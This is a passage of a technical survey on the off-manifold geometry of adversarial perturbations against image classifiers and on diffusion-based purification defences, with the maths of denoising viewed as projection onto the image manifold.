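Between 93% and 97% of the perturbation's squared length is off the manifold, and that part produces nearly all of the effect. But the tangent share is below the baseline only on CIFAR-10, where the difference is small enough that the averaging could account for it. If we divide each share by its number of directions, the MNIST classifier is about twice as sensitive to a typical tangent direction as to a typical normal one, the ImageNet classifier about 1.2 times as sensitive, and the CIFAR-10 classifier 0.9 times. Shamir and colleagues suggest that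 MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can already handle it well. In their model, training develops large gradients roughly perpendicular to the manifold. The gradients are roughly perpendicular, but a randomly oriented gradient would be too.

The distances in the last column mostly follow from the shares, so they add little separate evidence. If the classifier is nearly linear over such short distances, an attack confined to the tangent space must move the image $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ times as far as an unrestricted one, where $\tau$ is the tangent share. This predicts factors of 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, close to the measured ones. A classifier with a random gradient would give 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5. Attacks confined to the normal directions needed only 1% to 3% more distance than unrestricted ones, which also fits the linear prediction.

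The tangent spaces themselves are doubtful. Each belongs to the autoencoder's reconstruction of an image, which is some way from the image itself: 2.1 on average for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, in ℓ2 distance. The unrestricted perturbations had average lengths of only about 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15. On a curved manifold, the tangent directions at the reconstruction may differ from those at the image. (The mean squared errors reported alongside these distances imply much smaller ones, so one set of figures may be wrong. Even the smaller distances exceed the perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.)

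The number of dimensions is also uncertain. The diffusion-based estimates for MNIST were 66 to 152, several times the 16 that the autoencoder allows. With 130 dimensions, the random baseline would be 17%, and the attack's tangent share could also be much larger than 7.4%. For ImageNet, by contrast, 3,584 dimensions is probably far too many, since Pope and colleagues estimated 26 to 43 from neighbour distances.

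The example images are easier to trust than the percentages. When the attack makes the classifier label a handwritten 8 as a 2, the on-manifold component darkens the parts of the two loops that a person would erase to make a 2. When the attack makes it label a photograph of a plane as a ship, the on-manifold component tints the grass blue like the sea. The off-manifold components look like noise. In Shamir and colleagues' examples, adding only the off-manifold component almost changes the label, while adding only the on-manifold component barely changes the classifier's scores. So even a crude autoencoder finds directions that correspond to visible content, and an ordinary attack makes little use of them.

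### Measurements on known manifolds

Stutz and colleagues avoided having to learn the manifold by building their own dataset, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. To find the point on the manifold nearest to an attacked image, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched over these transformations. The search almost always returned the original image, so the distance from the attacked image to the manifold was essentially the length of the whole perturbation. They conclude that the perturbation leaves the manifold almost at a right angle.

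With letter and typeface fixed, however, only six numbers describe an image: two for the shift, two for the shear, and one each for scale and rotation. The image has 784 pixels, so the random baseline is $6/784$, or 0.8%. A random perturbation's distance from the tangent space would be $\sqrt{1 - 0.008}$, or 99.6%, of its length. The experiment shows that the attacks don't run along the manifold, but random noise would have given practically the same result.

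The same applies to their measurement on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters. They approximated the manifold by the flat space through the test image and its 50 nearest neighbours, and again found that the distance to the manifold matched the length of the perturbation. For a random perturbation, the distance to this flat space would be about 97% of the perturbation's length. But EMNIST offers one piece of evidence that doesn't require approximating the manifold. Some background pixels have the same value in every image, so any attack that changes them moves the image off the manifold.

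Kindermans and Staats provide a better test by comparing how the two kinds of movement affect the classifier. On their pictures of curves, the pixel attack caused far more errors than the attack on the parameters. Each curve is a chain of 100 points in the plane, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions among 3,600 pixel values, which gives a baseline of at most 5.6%. The codimension is still high, but a search restricted to the manifold had plenty of room to find errors. As they strengthened the parameter attack, accuracy fell at first and then rose again. A large change to the parameters often gives a curve with a different correct answer, which they recomputed each time, and the new curve is sometimes easier to classify.

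### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Attacks mostly leave the manifold, but adversarial examples also exist on it. An on-manifold adversarial example has to be a plausible image that still belongs to its original class, since turning a real 5 into a real 6 would fool nobody. To find such examples, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class, a VAE-GAN, which combines an autoencoder with a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. If $z$ is the code of an image with label $y$, the attack looks for a change $\zeta$ in the code that increases the classifier's loss $\mathcal L$:

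$$\max_{\zeta}\ \mathcal L\bigl(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\bigr)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta.$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the decoder and $f$ is the classifier. If the decoder for 8s has learned its class well, it generates only 8s, so the label stays valid. The attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8 and the collar of a pullover. These adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones and usually changed the pixels more.

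To support their view that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more training images, both the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. The relationship was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where their generative models were less accurate.

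The results on curve pictures are consistent with this. Of the classifier's ordinary mistakes, 53% lay very close to the true boundary between crossing and non-crossing curves, compared with 6% of all test images. The on-manifold adversarial errors also tended to be near the boundary, where people find the pictures ambiguous. Ordinary pixel attacks succeeded on both easy and difficult curves. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution to 120 × 120, the strongest on-manifold attack reduced accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%, while pixel attacks became more effective.

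*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest case against the idea that adversarial examples must leave the data manifold. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. After training on 50 million points, a network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack restricted to the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

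They also proved that this is unavoidable unless the error rate is extremely low. Suppose a classifier gets a fraction $p$ of the inner sphere right. Among all error regions of a given size, the one farthest from a typical point is a cap around a pole. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, and even a small cap extends almost that far. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

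$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With 1% errors and $n = 500$, this is about 0.10. No property of the classifier other than its error rate enters the bound.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to images. A sphere in 500 dimensions is itself 499-dimensional, with only one normal direction at each point, so even a random perturbation has on average 99.8% of its squared length along the manifold. An attack on this dataset can therefore move almost only along the manifold. The effect also depends on a high intrinsic dimension. The bound rises to about 0.42 in 30 dimensions, and the attack found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions. Estimates for real images range from a few dozen dimensions to a few hundred, so they fall on both sides of this threshold.

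Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error region for MNIST that contains 1% of the digits but is, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network with a lower error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Since the error rate on natural digits does not by itself force adversarial examples to be this close, something besides the geometry of the data must be responsible on MNIST.

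Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, use real datasets to argue that on-manifold attacks are at least as dangerous as ordinary ones. They applied PGD separately to the pixels and to the codes of a generative model, as Stutz and colleagues had done. The table gives the accuracy that remained after each attack.

| Dataset | Training of the classifier | No attack | Pixel attack | Attack on the code |
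|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | standard | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

With standard training, the attack on the code was stronger only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. With adversarial training, it was far stronger on all three datasets. However, the two attacks were not held to the same limit. Xiao and colleagues chose the limit on the code by how good the generated images looked, and they acknowledge that the result can be far from the original in pixels. The comparison therefore shows that adversarial training on small pixel changes gives little protection against larger, plausible-looking ones, but not which directions are more dangerous for a perturbation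 of a given length.

A second experiment by Xiao and colleagues does use the same ℓ2 limit for every attack. For each CIFAR-10 class, they computed the eigenvectors of the images' covariance matrix and ranked these directions by how much the images vary along them. They then confined each attack to 500 directions. Accuracy fell to 12% when attacks used the top 500 and to 22% with the bottom 500. It fell to about 5% when attacks could use all 3,072.

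They call the top directions on-manifold, but this is a loose use of the term, because a flat subspace large enough to contain a curved manifold also contains many directions that are normal to it at any given image. A perturbation within the top 500 directions may still produce something that is not a natural image, just as a point in the plane of a circle need not be on the circle. A more cautious reading is that the classifier is somewhat more sensitive to directions in which images vary a lot, as in the linear example. The 22% is just as informative, because images hardly vary in the bottom 500 directions, yet an attack confined to them still makes the classifier mislabel most images.

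For an adversarially trained classifier, the equivalent accuracies with 1,000 directions are 58.74% and 66.43%. The paper's text gives the lower accuracy for the bottom directions, but according to its heading and conclusion the top directions are more dangerous, so the two numbers were probably swapped.

### Detection by diffusion inversion

A diffusion model is a natural stand-in, since the defence also uses one. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, tested whether a diffusion model transforms attacked images differently from clean ones. They ran DDIM backwards, which turns an image into noise without adding anything random, and then forwards to recover a slightly different image. They did this for 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked images and trained an ordinary classifier to tell the two sets of recovered images apart.

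On CIFAR-10, this detector's accuracy was 97.4% against AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks, and 95.4% against PGD. On ImageNet, it detected PGD with 93% accuracy even at a perturbation limit of 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit. That result required 1,000 denoising steps. Accuracy fell to 80% with 500 steps and to 53% with 250, where guessing would give 50%.

Lorenz and colleagues take this as compelling evidence that adversarial examples do not lie on the manifold the diffusion model has learned. The detector shows that attacks leave a systematic trace, but a supervised detector can use any regular difference between the two sets of images, not only distance from the manifold. If leaving the manifold were the common sign of an attack, a detector trained on some attacks should recognise others, yet transfer to unfamiliar attacks was very low. The detector also recognised 99.9%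 of images from DiffAttack, which makes its changes inside a diffusion model's latent space and should therefore stay closer to the manifold than PGD. In the same comparison on CIFAR-10, a method based on the frequency spectrum, with no diffusion model, reached 97.3%. Random noise of the same size as the attacks would have been a useful control, because it is also almost entirely off-manifold.

### Gradients after adversarial training

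Most of these measurements so far concern classifiers with standard training. Adversarial training changes the direction of the gradient. An attack on a standard classifier looks like noise, but a large perturbation along the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier begins to resemble the target class. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

A linear classifier shows why this happens. Suppose that an attacker can move an image $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$ by up to $\varepsilon$ in ℓ2 distance. The worst perturbation runs along the weight vector $w$ and reduces the margin $y\,w\cdot x$ to

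$$y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|.$$

Adversarial training maximises this smaller margin. If the images lie in a flat subspace, the perpendicular weights $w_\perp$ do not affect the first term, but they increase $\|w\|$, which reduces the margin through the second term, so the best choice is $w_\perp = 0$. All of the gradient then lies along the manifold, whereas standard training leaves $w_\perp$ at its initial value.

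Xiao and colleagues derive a more gradual version for directions with a little variance. They model each class as a Gaussian cloud and classify with the estimated mean and covariance, so the weight on a direction is proportional to the difference between the class means divided by the estimated variance. In a slightly modified version of adversarial training that they can solve exactly, the estimate of a true variance $\lambda$ grows by the factor

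$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{L\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{L\lambda}+\frac14},$$

where $L$ is a penalty on the size of the perturbation. For a high-variance direction with $L\lambda = 100$ the factor is 1.02, and for a low-variance one with $L\lambda = 0.01$ it is about 110. Adversarial training thus leaves the weights on the main directions almost unchanged and nearly removes those on the directions in which images barely vary.

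Shamir and colleagues describe the same change in terms of their dimples. Adversarial training moves the training points off the manifold but keeps their correct labels, so the dimples in the decision boundary have to become deeper. The distance to the boundary then grows in the normal directions but stays roughly the same along the manifold, and the gradient tilts towards the manifold. They did not measure the tangent share of an adversarially trained network, but the high success rate of attacks on the code against such networks is consistent with their proposed explanation.

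A gradient that looks meaningful may still be mostly off-manifold. Kindermans and Staats made a network robust by training it with Gaussian noise. Attacks on this network concentrated on the places where the curve crossed or nearly crossed itself, which a person would also target. Because they knew the manifold, they could split these perturbations exactly, and most of the power still came from the off-manifold component. Such perturbations can look meaningful because a person notices the part that resembles a picture, however small it is.

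### What "partly off-manifold" means

The tangent share depends on the image, the classifier and the attack. Shamir and colleagues' figures of 3% to 7% are for ℓ2 attacks on classifiers with standard training. An ℓ∞ attack changes every pixel by the same magnitude, which turns the perturbation away from the gradient, so its share may differ. Adversarial training probably raises the share. An attacker who restricts the search to the manifold can raise it to 100%, but needs a larger perturbation.

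The off-manifold share also does not explain why a classifier responds to a perturbation. A direction can count as off-manifold because natural images never vary along it, or because the autoencoder was too coarse to reproduce a faint but predictive texture. The measurements cannot distinguish these cases. None of them used the diffusion-based method of Stanczuk and colleagues, which estimates the normal directions at the image itself and would avoid the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

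The tangent share can predict how much of an attack survives an ideal projection. Liu and Wei's attacks at the usual CIFAR-10 limit had an ℓ2 length of about 1.1. With a tangent share of 3.2%, the on-manifold component would have a length of $1.1\sqrt{0.032} \approx 0.2$. On Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack along the manifold had to be more than nine times as long, 1.87 on average, to change the label. If these figures hold even approximately, exact projection would restore the original label for most images attacked in this way. The same would be true for random noise of length 1.1, because nearly all of either perturbation lies in directions that projection removes.

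## How denoising approximates projection

The image manifold has no known explicit formula, so a purifier has to approximate projection with a model trained on images. Researchers tried several kinds of generative model before diffusion models, but attacks designed to account for the purifier defeated most of these earlier defences.

### Earlier projection defences

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) trained an autoencoder to reproduce only ordinary images, so it should move an attacked image back towards them. A detector first rejected suspicious images, and the autoencoder processed the rest before classification.

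In *PixelDefend*, Song and colleagues (2017) used a PixelCNN, a network that assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible values of every colour channel. They searched for the most probable image within a small distance of the input, choosing the values greedily.

The method closest to the definition of projection is that of Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*. They trained a generator $G$, which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image, and treated its possible outputs as the manifold. For each input $x$, they used gradient descent from several random starting points to search for

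$$\min_z \|G(z)-x\|^2,$$

and passed the resulting image to the classifier. A perfect generator could reproduce every natural image, so in theory the search would leave clean images unchanged. They tested the defence only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

Meng and Chen found that an attack on their autoencoder fooled it every time. They therefore relied on secrecy. The defender would train several autoencoders, whose weights the attacker would not know, and pick one at random for each image. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained 32 autoencoders of their own and attacked all of them at once, and the resulting perturbations also fooled the defender's autoencoders. A standard attack on the purifier and classifier together defeated APE-GAN, a similar defence whose network learns to turn attacked images into clean ones. The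 table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations.

| Defence | Dataset | Length without the defence | Length with the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 99% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 100% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 100% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 100% |

The attack made the purifier, APE-GAN, enlarge the perturbation. By the distortion measure that Carlini and Wagner used, the attacked images were 4.3 from the originals and APE-GAN's outputs were 5.8 from them.

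PixelDefend and Defense-GAN seemed harder to attack because computing gradients through PixelDefend's long chain of pixel choices or Defense-GAN's gradient-descent loop takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) avoided this problem by running the real purifier forwards but replacing it with a simple differentiable function when computing gradients. If the purifier changes images only slightly, the replacement can simply be the identity function. This attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, compared with the 46% that Song and colleagues had claimed.

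Athalye and colleagues first attacked Defense-GAN by finding adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. An exact projection would return these images unchanged, so it would offer no protection. Defense-GAN resisted this attack because its search did not reliably recover the original image, even when the generator could produce it exactly. A second attack, using approximate gradients, succeeded on 45% of MNIST images. The remaining accuracy of 55% is therefore weak evidence for projection, since exact projection would have done worse.

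### Gaussian noise is almost perpendicular to the manifold

A denoiser is trained to recover a clean image $x_0$ from $x_0+\sigma\epsilon$, not explicitly to find the nearest point on a manifold. The two tasks are nearly the same because few of the directions in which Gaussian noise moves an image are tangent to the manifold.

Suppose that the manifold is flat near $x_0$. The noise has a tangent component of length about $\sigma\sqrt d$ and a normal component of length about $\sigma\sqrt{n-d}$. Projection removes the normal component and keeps the tangent one, so the projected image is about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the clean image. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $d = 30$, the noisy image is 5.5 from the manifold, and its projection is 0.55 from the clean image. With $d = 300$, these distances are 5.3 and 1.7.

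In high dimensions the length of the noise is also predictable. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $n = 3{,}072$ it averages $\sigma\sqrt n \approx 5.54$, with a standard deviation of only 0.07. The noise level therefore gives the distance to the manifold to a good approximation:

$$\mathrm{dist}_{\mathcal K}(x_0+\sigma\epsilon)\approx\sigma\sqrt n .$$

Permenter and Yuan extend this argument to curved manifolds in their Proposition 3.1. It has two conditions: $n$ must be much larger than $d$, and $\sigma\sqrt n$ must be below the reach. With high probability, the noisy image $x_\sigma$ then satisfies

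$$\|\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal K}(x_\sigma)-x_0\|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac dn}\;\mathrm{dist}_{\mathcal K}(x_\sigma),$$

and its distance from the manifold equals $\sigma\sqrt n$ to within a factor of about $1+\sqrt{d/n}$. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.10 with 30 dimensions and 0.31 with 300.

The proof adds the two components of the noise one at a time. If we add only the normal component, and it is shorter than the reach, projection returns exactly $x_0$. Adding the tangent component then moves the noisy image by about $\sigma\sqrt d$. Within the reach, projection can magnify such a move by a limited factor at most. If $R$ is the reach and $\ell$ is a number slightly above $\sigma\sqrt n$ that the noise length is unlikely to exceed, this factor is $R/(R-\ell)$. The full bound is

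$$\|\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal K}(x_\sigma)-x_0\|\le\frac{R}{R-\ell}\cdot\frac{\sqrt d+s}{\sqrt{n-d}-\sqrt d-2s}\;\mathrm{dist}_{\mathcal K}(x_\sigma),$$

where a larger safety margin $s$ makes the bound looser but more likely to hold.

With $s = 3$, the second fraction is 0.19 for 30 dimensions and 0.69 for 300. If the noise is half as long as the reach, the first fraction is about 2. For 30 dimensions, the bound is about 39% of the distance to the manifold, which is still informative. For 300 dimensions it is about 139%, so it doesn't rule out the projection being farther from the clean image than from the noisy one. The true error is probably much smaller (33% on a flat manifold), but the theorem guarantees a good approximation only if the dimension is very low or the reach is many times the length of the noise.

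Nobody knows the reach of the image manifold, but the condition is easier to meet for perturbations of the size attackers use. On CIFAR-10, noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ requires a reach above 5.5, while noise of the same length as Liu and Wei's perturbations requires a reach just above 1.1.

### From the clean image to the denoiser's output

Proposition 3.1 compares the projection with the true clean image $x_0$, which a denoiser is not given. Permenter and Yuan call a hypothetical denoiser that always returns $x_0$ an oracle. A real denoiser can at best return the weighted mean of the possible clean images, so denoising approximates projection only if this mean is also close to the projection.

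The probability density of a noisy image $x$ given a clean image $q$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-q\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is largest for the $q$ nearest to $x$. If all images on the manifold are equally common, projection therefore returns the most likely clean image, as Wang, Avagyan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Accurate Manifold Denoising by Tunneling Riemannian Optimization*, point out. If some images are more common than others, the most likely clean image shifts towards the common ones. The mean can differ from the most likely image, but Wang and colleagues note that for small $\sigma$ it is within a distance of order $\sigma$ of the projection, except on a set of inputs whose total probability is also of order $\sigma$.

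An error of order $\sigma\sqrt d$ relative to the clean image counts as near-optimal. No method can do much better, because the tangent component of the noise turns one plausible image into another, and the original can't be identified from the result. The noise initially has length $\sigma\sqrt n$, so near-optimal denoising reduces the error by a factor of about $\sqrt{n/d}$, which is about ten for CIFAR-10 with $d = 30$.

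An exception for rare inputs would be a serious gap in a defence, since an attacker could look for exactly those inputs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising as Projection*, prove a bound without such an exception. If $\hat\pi_\sigma(x)$ is the output of an exact denoiser, then

$$\|\hat\pi_\sigma(x)-\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal K}(x)\|\le C\,\sigma\,|\log\sigma|$$

for every $x$ within a fixed distance of the manifold and every sufficiently small $\sigma$. They assume that:

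- the manifold is compact and smooth, and its curvature stays below a fixed limit;
- the probability density of the images on it varies smoothly and lies between two positive constants, so that no part of the manifold is arbitrarily rare;
- $x$ lies in a tube around the manifold that is thin compared with its curvature and in which the nearest point is unique.

The bound shrinks slightly more slowly than the noise. When $\sigma$ falls tenfold, from $0.1$ to $0.01$, $\sigma|\log\sigma|$ falls by a factor of five. The constant $C$ depends on the manifold and is not known for natural images, so the result gives a rate but not a value to compare with the size of a perturbation. The assumptions are also hard for natural images to meet, because unusual photographs are much rarer than typical ones, and some evidence suggests that different classes lie on manifolds of different dimensions. If they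 do, the theorem does not cover their union.

For compact convex sets, Zhang and colleagues obtain a stronger bound, $C\sigma$, that holds at any noise level and any distance. Natural images do not form a convex set, however, because the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, which is usually not a natural image.

Non-convexity matters most near points with more than one nearest neighbour on the manifold. Midway between a cat image and a dog image, projection has two equally valid results, while the denoiser returns a blend of them. A small change to the input can then shift the output towards either animal. This cannot happen well within the manifold's reach, so both theorems restrict the distance from the manifold.

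### Many small steps as gradient descent

Permenter and Yuan interpret DDIM, the deterministic sampler, as gradient descent on half the squared distance to the manifold,

$$f(y)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{dist}_{\mathcal K}(y)^2,\qquad \nabla f(y)=y-\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal K}(y).$$

The gradient points from the projection to $y$, so a step against it leads straight towards the manifold. If denoising gives the exact projection, the predicted noise $\sigma_t\epsilon_\theta$ equals this gradient, and the DDIM step becomes

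$$y_{t-1}=y_t-\Bigl(1-\frac{\sigma_{t-1}}{\sigma_t}\Bigr)\bigl(y_t-\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal K}(y_t)\bigr).$$

A step from $\sigma = 0.2$ to $\sigma = 0.1$ covers half of the remaining distance. If the distance was $\sigma_t\sqrt n$ before the step, it is $\sigma_{t-1}\sqrt n$ afterwards, so the noise level matches the distance at every step.

In this ideal case, the image moves in a straight line, and a single step to zero noise would reach the same point. Extra steps help only because real denoisers make errors. Permenter and Yuan therefore allow the denoised image to miss the projection by up to a fraction $\eta$ of the image's distance to the manifold, provided that $\sigma\sqrt n$ is within a factor $\nu$ of that distance. A step that would ideally cover a fraction $\beta$ of the distance then multiplies the distance by a factor between $1-\beta(1+\eta)$ and $1-\beta(1-\eta)$. The noise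 level has to fall slowly enough for $\sigma\sqrt n$ to stay within a factor $\nu$ of the distance.

For CIFAR-10 they estimate $\eta\le0.1$ and $\nu=2$. With these values and the best schedule their theorem allows, the guaranteed final distance tends to at most $2^{-9}$ (1/512) of the starting distance as the number of steps grows. Because it does not fall to zero, they recommend ending with a full step to the denoised image.

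The estimate of $\eta$ comes from a test that used the CIFAR-10 training set as the "manifold". For a finite set, the ideal denoiser is an explicit weighted average of the training images, and projection means finding the nearest one. Permenter and Yuan compared the two along 10,000 DDIM trajectories and found a small relative error throughout. The test supports the geometric argument, but it did not use a trained network or measure the distance to unseen natural images. The test points also came from a sampler generating images rather than from an attacker.

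They also show that the relative error is small at very high noise, when $\sigma\sqrt n$ is much larger than the greatest distance between any two images. Any weighted average of images is then close to the projection, relative to the distance from the noisy image to the manifold. This is useful for generating images but not for purification, where the output has to keep the content of the input image. A purifier that returned the same grey average for every input would satisfy this error bound at high noise.

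Even during ordinary image generation, the noise level can drift from the true distance to the manifold. In *Enhancing Sample Generation of Diffusion Models using Noise Level Correction*, Abuduweili, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe how errors accumulate over the steps, making the mismatch largest near the end. The denoised image can then land off the manifold, so they trained a small additional network to correct the noise level at each step. In purification, the mismatch can exist from the start, because an attacked image comes with no known noise level and the defender has to choose the timestep.

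### How much each direction shrinks

So far, every direction has been either tangent or normal. Natural images also vary slightly in many directions that are neither clearly one nor the other, and a Gaussian model shows what denoising does to these. Suppose that images deviate from their mean along some direction by a Gaussian amount $u$ with variance $\lambda$. The noisy image deviates by $v=u+\sigma\epsilon$, which has variance $\lambda+\sigma^2$. The covariance of $u$ and $v$ is $\lambda$, so the best estimate of $u$ is

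$$\hat u=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2}\,v .$$

One-step denoising thus multiplies the deviation by $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. In a normal direction $\lambda$ is zero and nothing remains, just as with projection.

Zhang and colleagues derive the same result for Gaussian data in a flat subspace and show that the denoised image minimises

$$\|x-z\|^2+\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{z_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

over all points $z$ in the subspace, where $z_i$ is the deviation along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ the variance there. The first term alone would give the projection. The second penalises deviations that are unusual for natural images, and it vanishes as the noise goes to zero.

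DDIM shrinks the deviation less. In the limit of many small steps, its update becomes a differential equation in the noise level $s$, which falls from $\sigma$ to zero. The deviation changes at a rate equal to the predicted noise:

$$\frac{dv}{ds}=\frac{v-\hat u}{s}=\frac{s\,v}{\lambda+s^2}.$$

Dividing by $v$ gives

$$\frac{d\ln v}{ds}=\frac{s}{\lambda+s^2}=\frac12\,\frac{d\ln(\lambda+s^2)}{ds},$$

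so $v$ stays proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda+s^2}$. By the time the noise level reaches zero, the sampler has multiplied the original deviation by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2}} .$$

The two factors depend only on how the variance of the images compares with that of the noise.

| Image variance relative to noise variance, $\lambda/\sigma^2$ | Kept by one-step denoising | Kept by the deterministic sampler |
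|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The square root arises because noisy images have variance $\lambda+\sigma^2$ along the direction, and a sampler that generates realistic images has to bring this back to $\lambda$. One-step denoising reduces the variance further, to $\lambda^2/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$, so its outputs look blurry. Along directions where images vary little, one-step denoising removes more of a perturbation than the sampler does, but it also removes more of the image's own detail.

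Both maps are linear in this model, so they scale a perturbation by the same factor as the image's own deviation. The noise level determines which directions count as part of the manifold. Components along directions with variance far above $\sigma^2$ are almost unchanged, while those along directions with variance far below it behave as if they were normal to the manifold.

### Where the analogy ends

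The proof of Proposition 3.1 relies on the noise being random to keep its tangent component short, but an attacker chooses the perturbation. Ordinary attacks on classifiers with standard training also seem to put only a small share of the perturbation in tangent directions, so the proposition's conclusion may roughly hold for them. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who knows about the purifier and searches along the manifold, as Athalye and colleagues did with Defense-GAN.

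An attacker who chooses the perturbation does not necessarily defeat the purifier, however. In the linear example, an exact denoiser at low noise would restrict even an attacker with full knowledge to the subspace, where the shortest successful perturbation is about 2.9 times as long. Zhang and colleagues' bound also holds for every point in the tube around the manifold, including points chosen by an attacker.

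That bound requires an exact denoiser, and this is harder to guarantee against an attacker. Inputs that Gaussian noise almost never produces contribute almost nothing to a network's average training error, so the network can be badly wrong on them even if that average is low. Zhang and colleagues note that their analysis extends to an imperfect network by adding its error $\delta$ at the input in question:

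$$C\sigma|\log\sigma|+\delta .$$

When the noise is random, the typical $\delta$ matters, but an attacker can search for inputs where $\delta$ is large, just as attacks on a classifier search for inputs that it misclassifies. The enlarged perturbations in the outputs of APE-GAN, an earlier purifier, are an example.

The noise level given to the network matters for the same reason. An exact denoiser set to a very low noise level would still find the nearest image for any point in the tube, even a point much farther than $\sigma\sqrt n$ from that image. A trained network was trained on almost no such points, because its training inputs at each noise level lie in a thin shell at about that distance.

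At low noise, the theorems are most accurate but trained networks are least accurate. *SSI-DM* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared trained networks' score estimates with the exact scores on artificial data and found significant relative errors near zero noise. Near zero noise, the true score grows like $1/\sigma^2$ at a fixed distance from the manifold, but only like $1/\sigma$ along a sampling trajectory, because the distance shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$. The paper is about running diffusion models backwards for image editing, but small adversarial perturbations correspond to the same low noise levels. Its remedy was to add a little Gaussian noise to the image first, which moves it out of the range where the network is least accurate.

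## Matching the diffusion timestep to the size of the perturbation

Because Gaussian noise of level $\sigma$ moves an image about $\sigma\sqrt n$ away from the manifold, an obvious rule for a perturbation $v$ of known length is to treat it as noise of the same length and start denoising at the timestep $t$ where

$$\sigma(t)=\frac{\|v\|}{\sqrt n}.$$

The right-hand side is the root-mean-square size of $v$ per colour value, in the diffusion model's units, and the solution is the matched timestep. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to test explanations of classifiers rather than to defend classifiers against attack.

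### Projection in an attribution benchmark

A feature-attribution method estimates which parts of an input a classifier relied on. For each image it returns a vector $v$ with one number per colour value. In the simplest method, $v$ is the gradient of the classifier's output. The GOAR benchmark tests such methods by subtracting $v$ from every image, retraining a classifier on the results and counting the images the new classifier gets wrong. If $v$ captured what distinguishes the classes, the count should be high.

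Subtraction alone gives misleading results. Because $v$ depends on the class, its off-manifold component can act as a hidden label, and the retrained classifier can learn to rely on it instead of what is left of the image. Park and colleagues therefore project each shifted image back onto the manifold. They adapt SDEdit, an image-editing method that adds a little Gaussian noise to an image and then denoises it with a diffusion model, by replacing its random sampler with a deterministic one so that sampling does not alter important parts of the image.

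Without projection, every attribution method scored worse than a random vector, and the methods were hard to tell apart. The retrained classifier's gradients also showed grid-like patterns. With projection, its gradients resembled those of a classifier trained on the original images, so projection removed a class-dependent pattern that a network would otherwise have learned. This test is demanding in one respect, because the network could have learned any remaining trace of the pattern from a whole training set.

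The vectors in the ablation came from attribution methods, and nobody searched for perturbations that would survive the projection, so it does not test the defense under attack. Because the ablation removes the whole projection step, it also cannot show whether the matched timestep works better than any other.

### From the norm to the timestep

The classifier and the diffusion model measure colour on different scales, so the code first converts the length of $v$:

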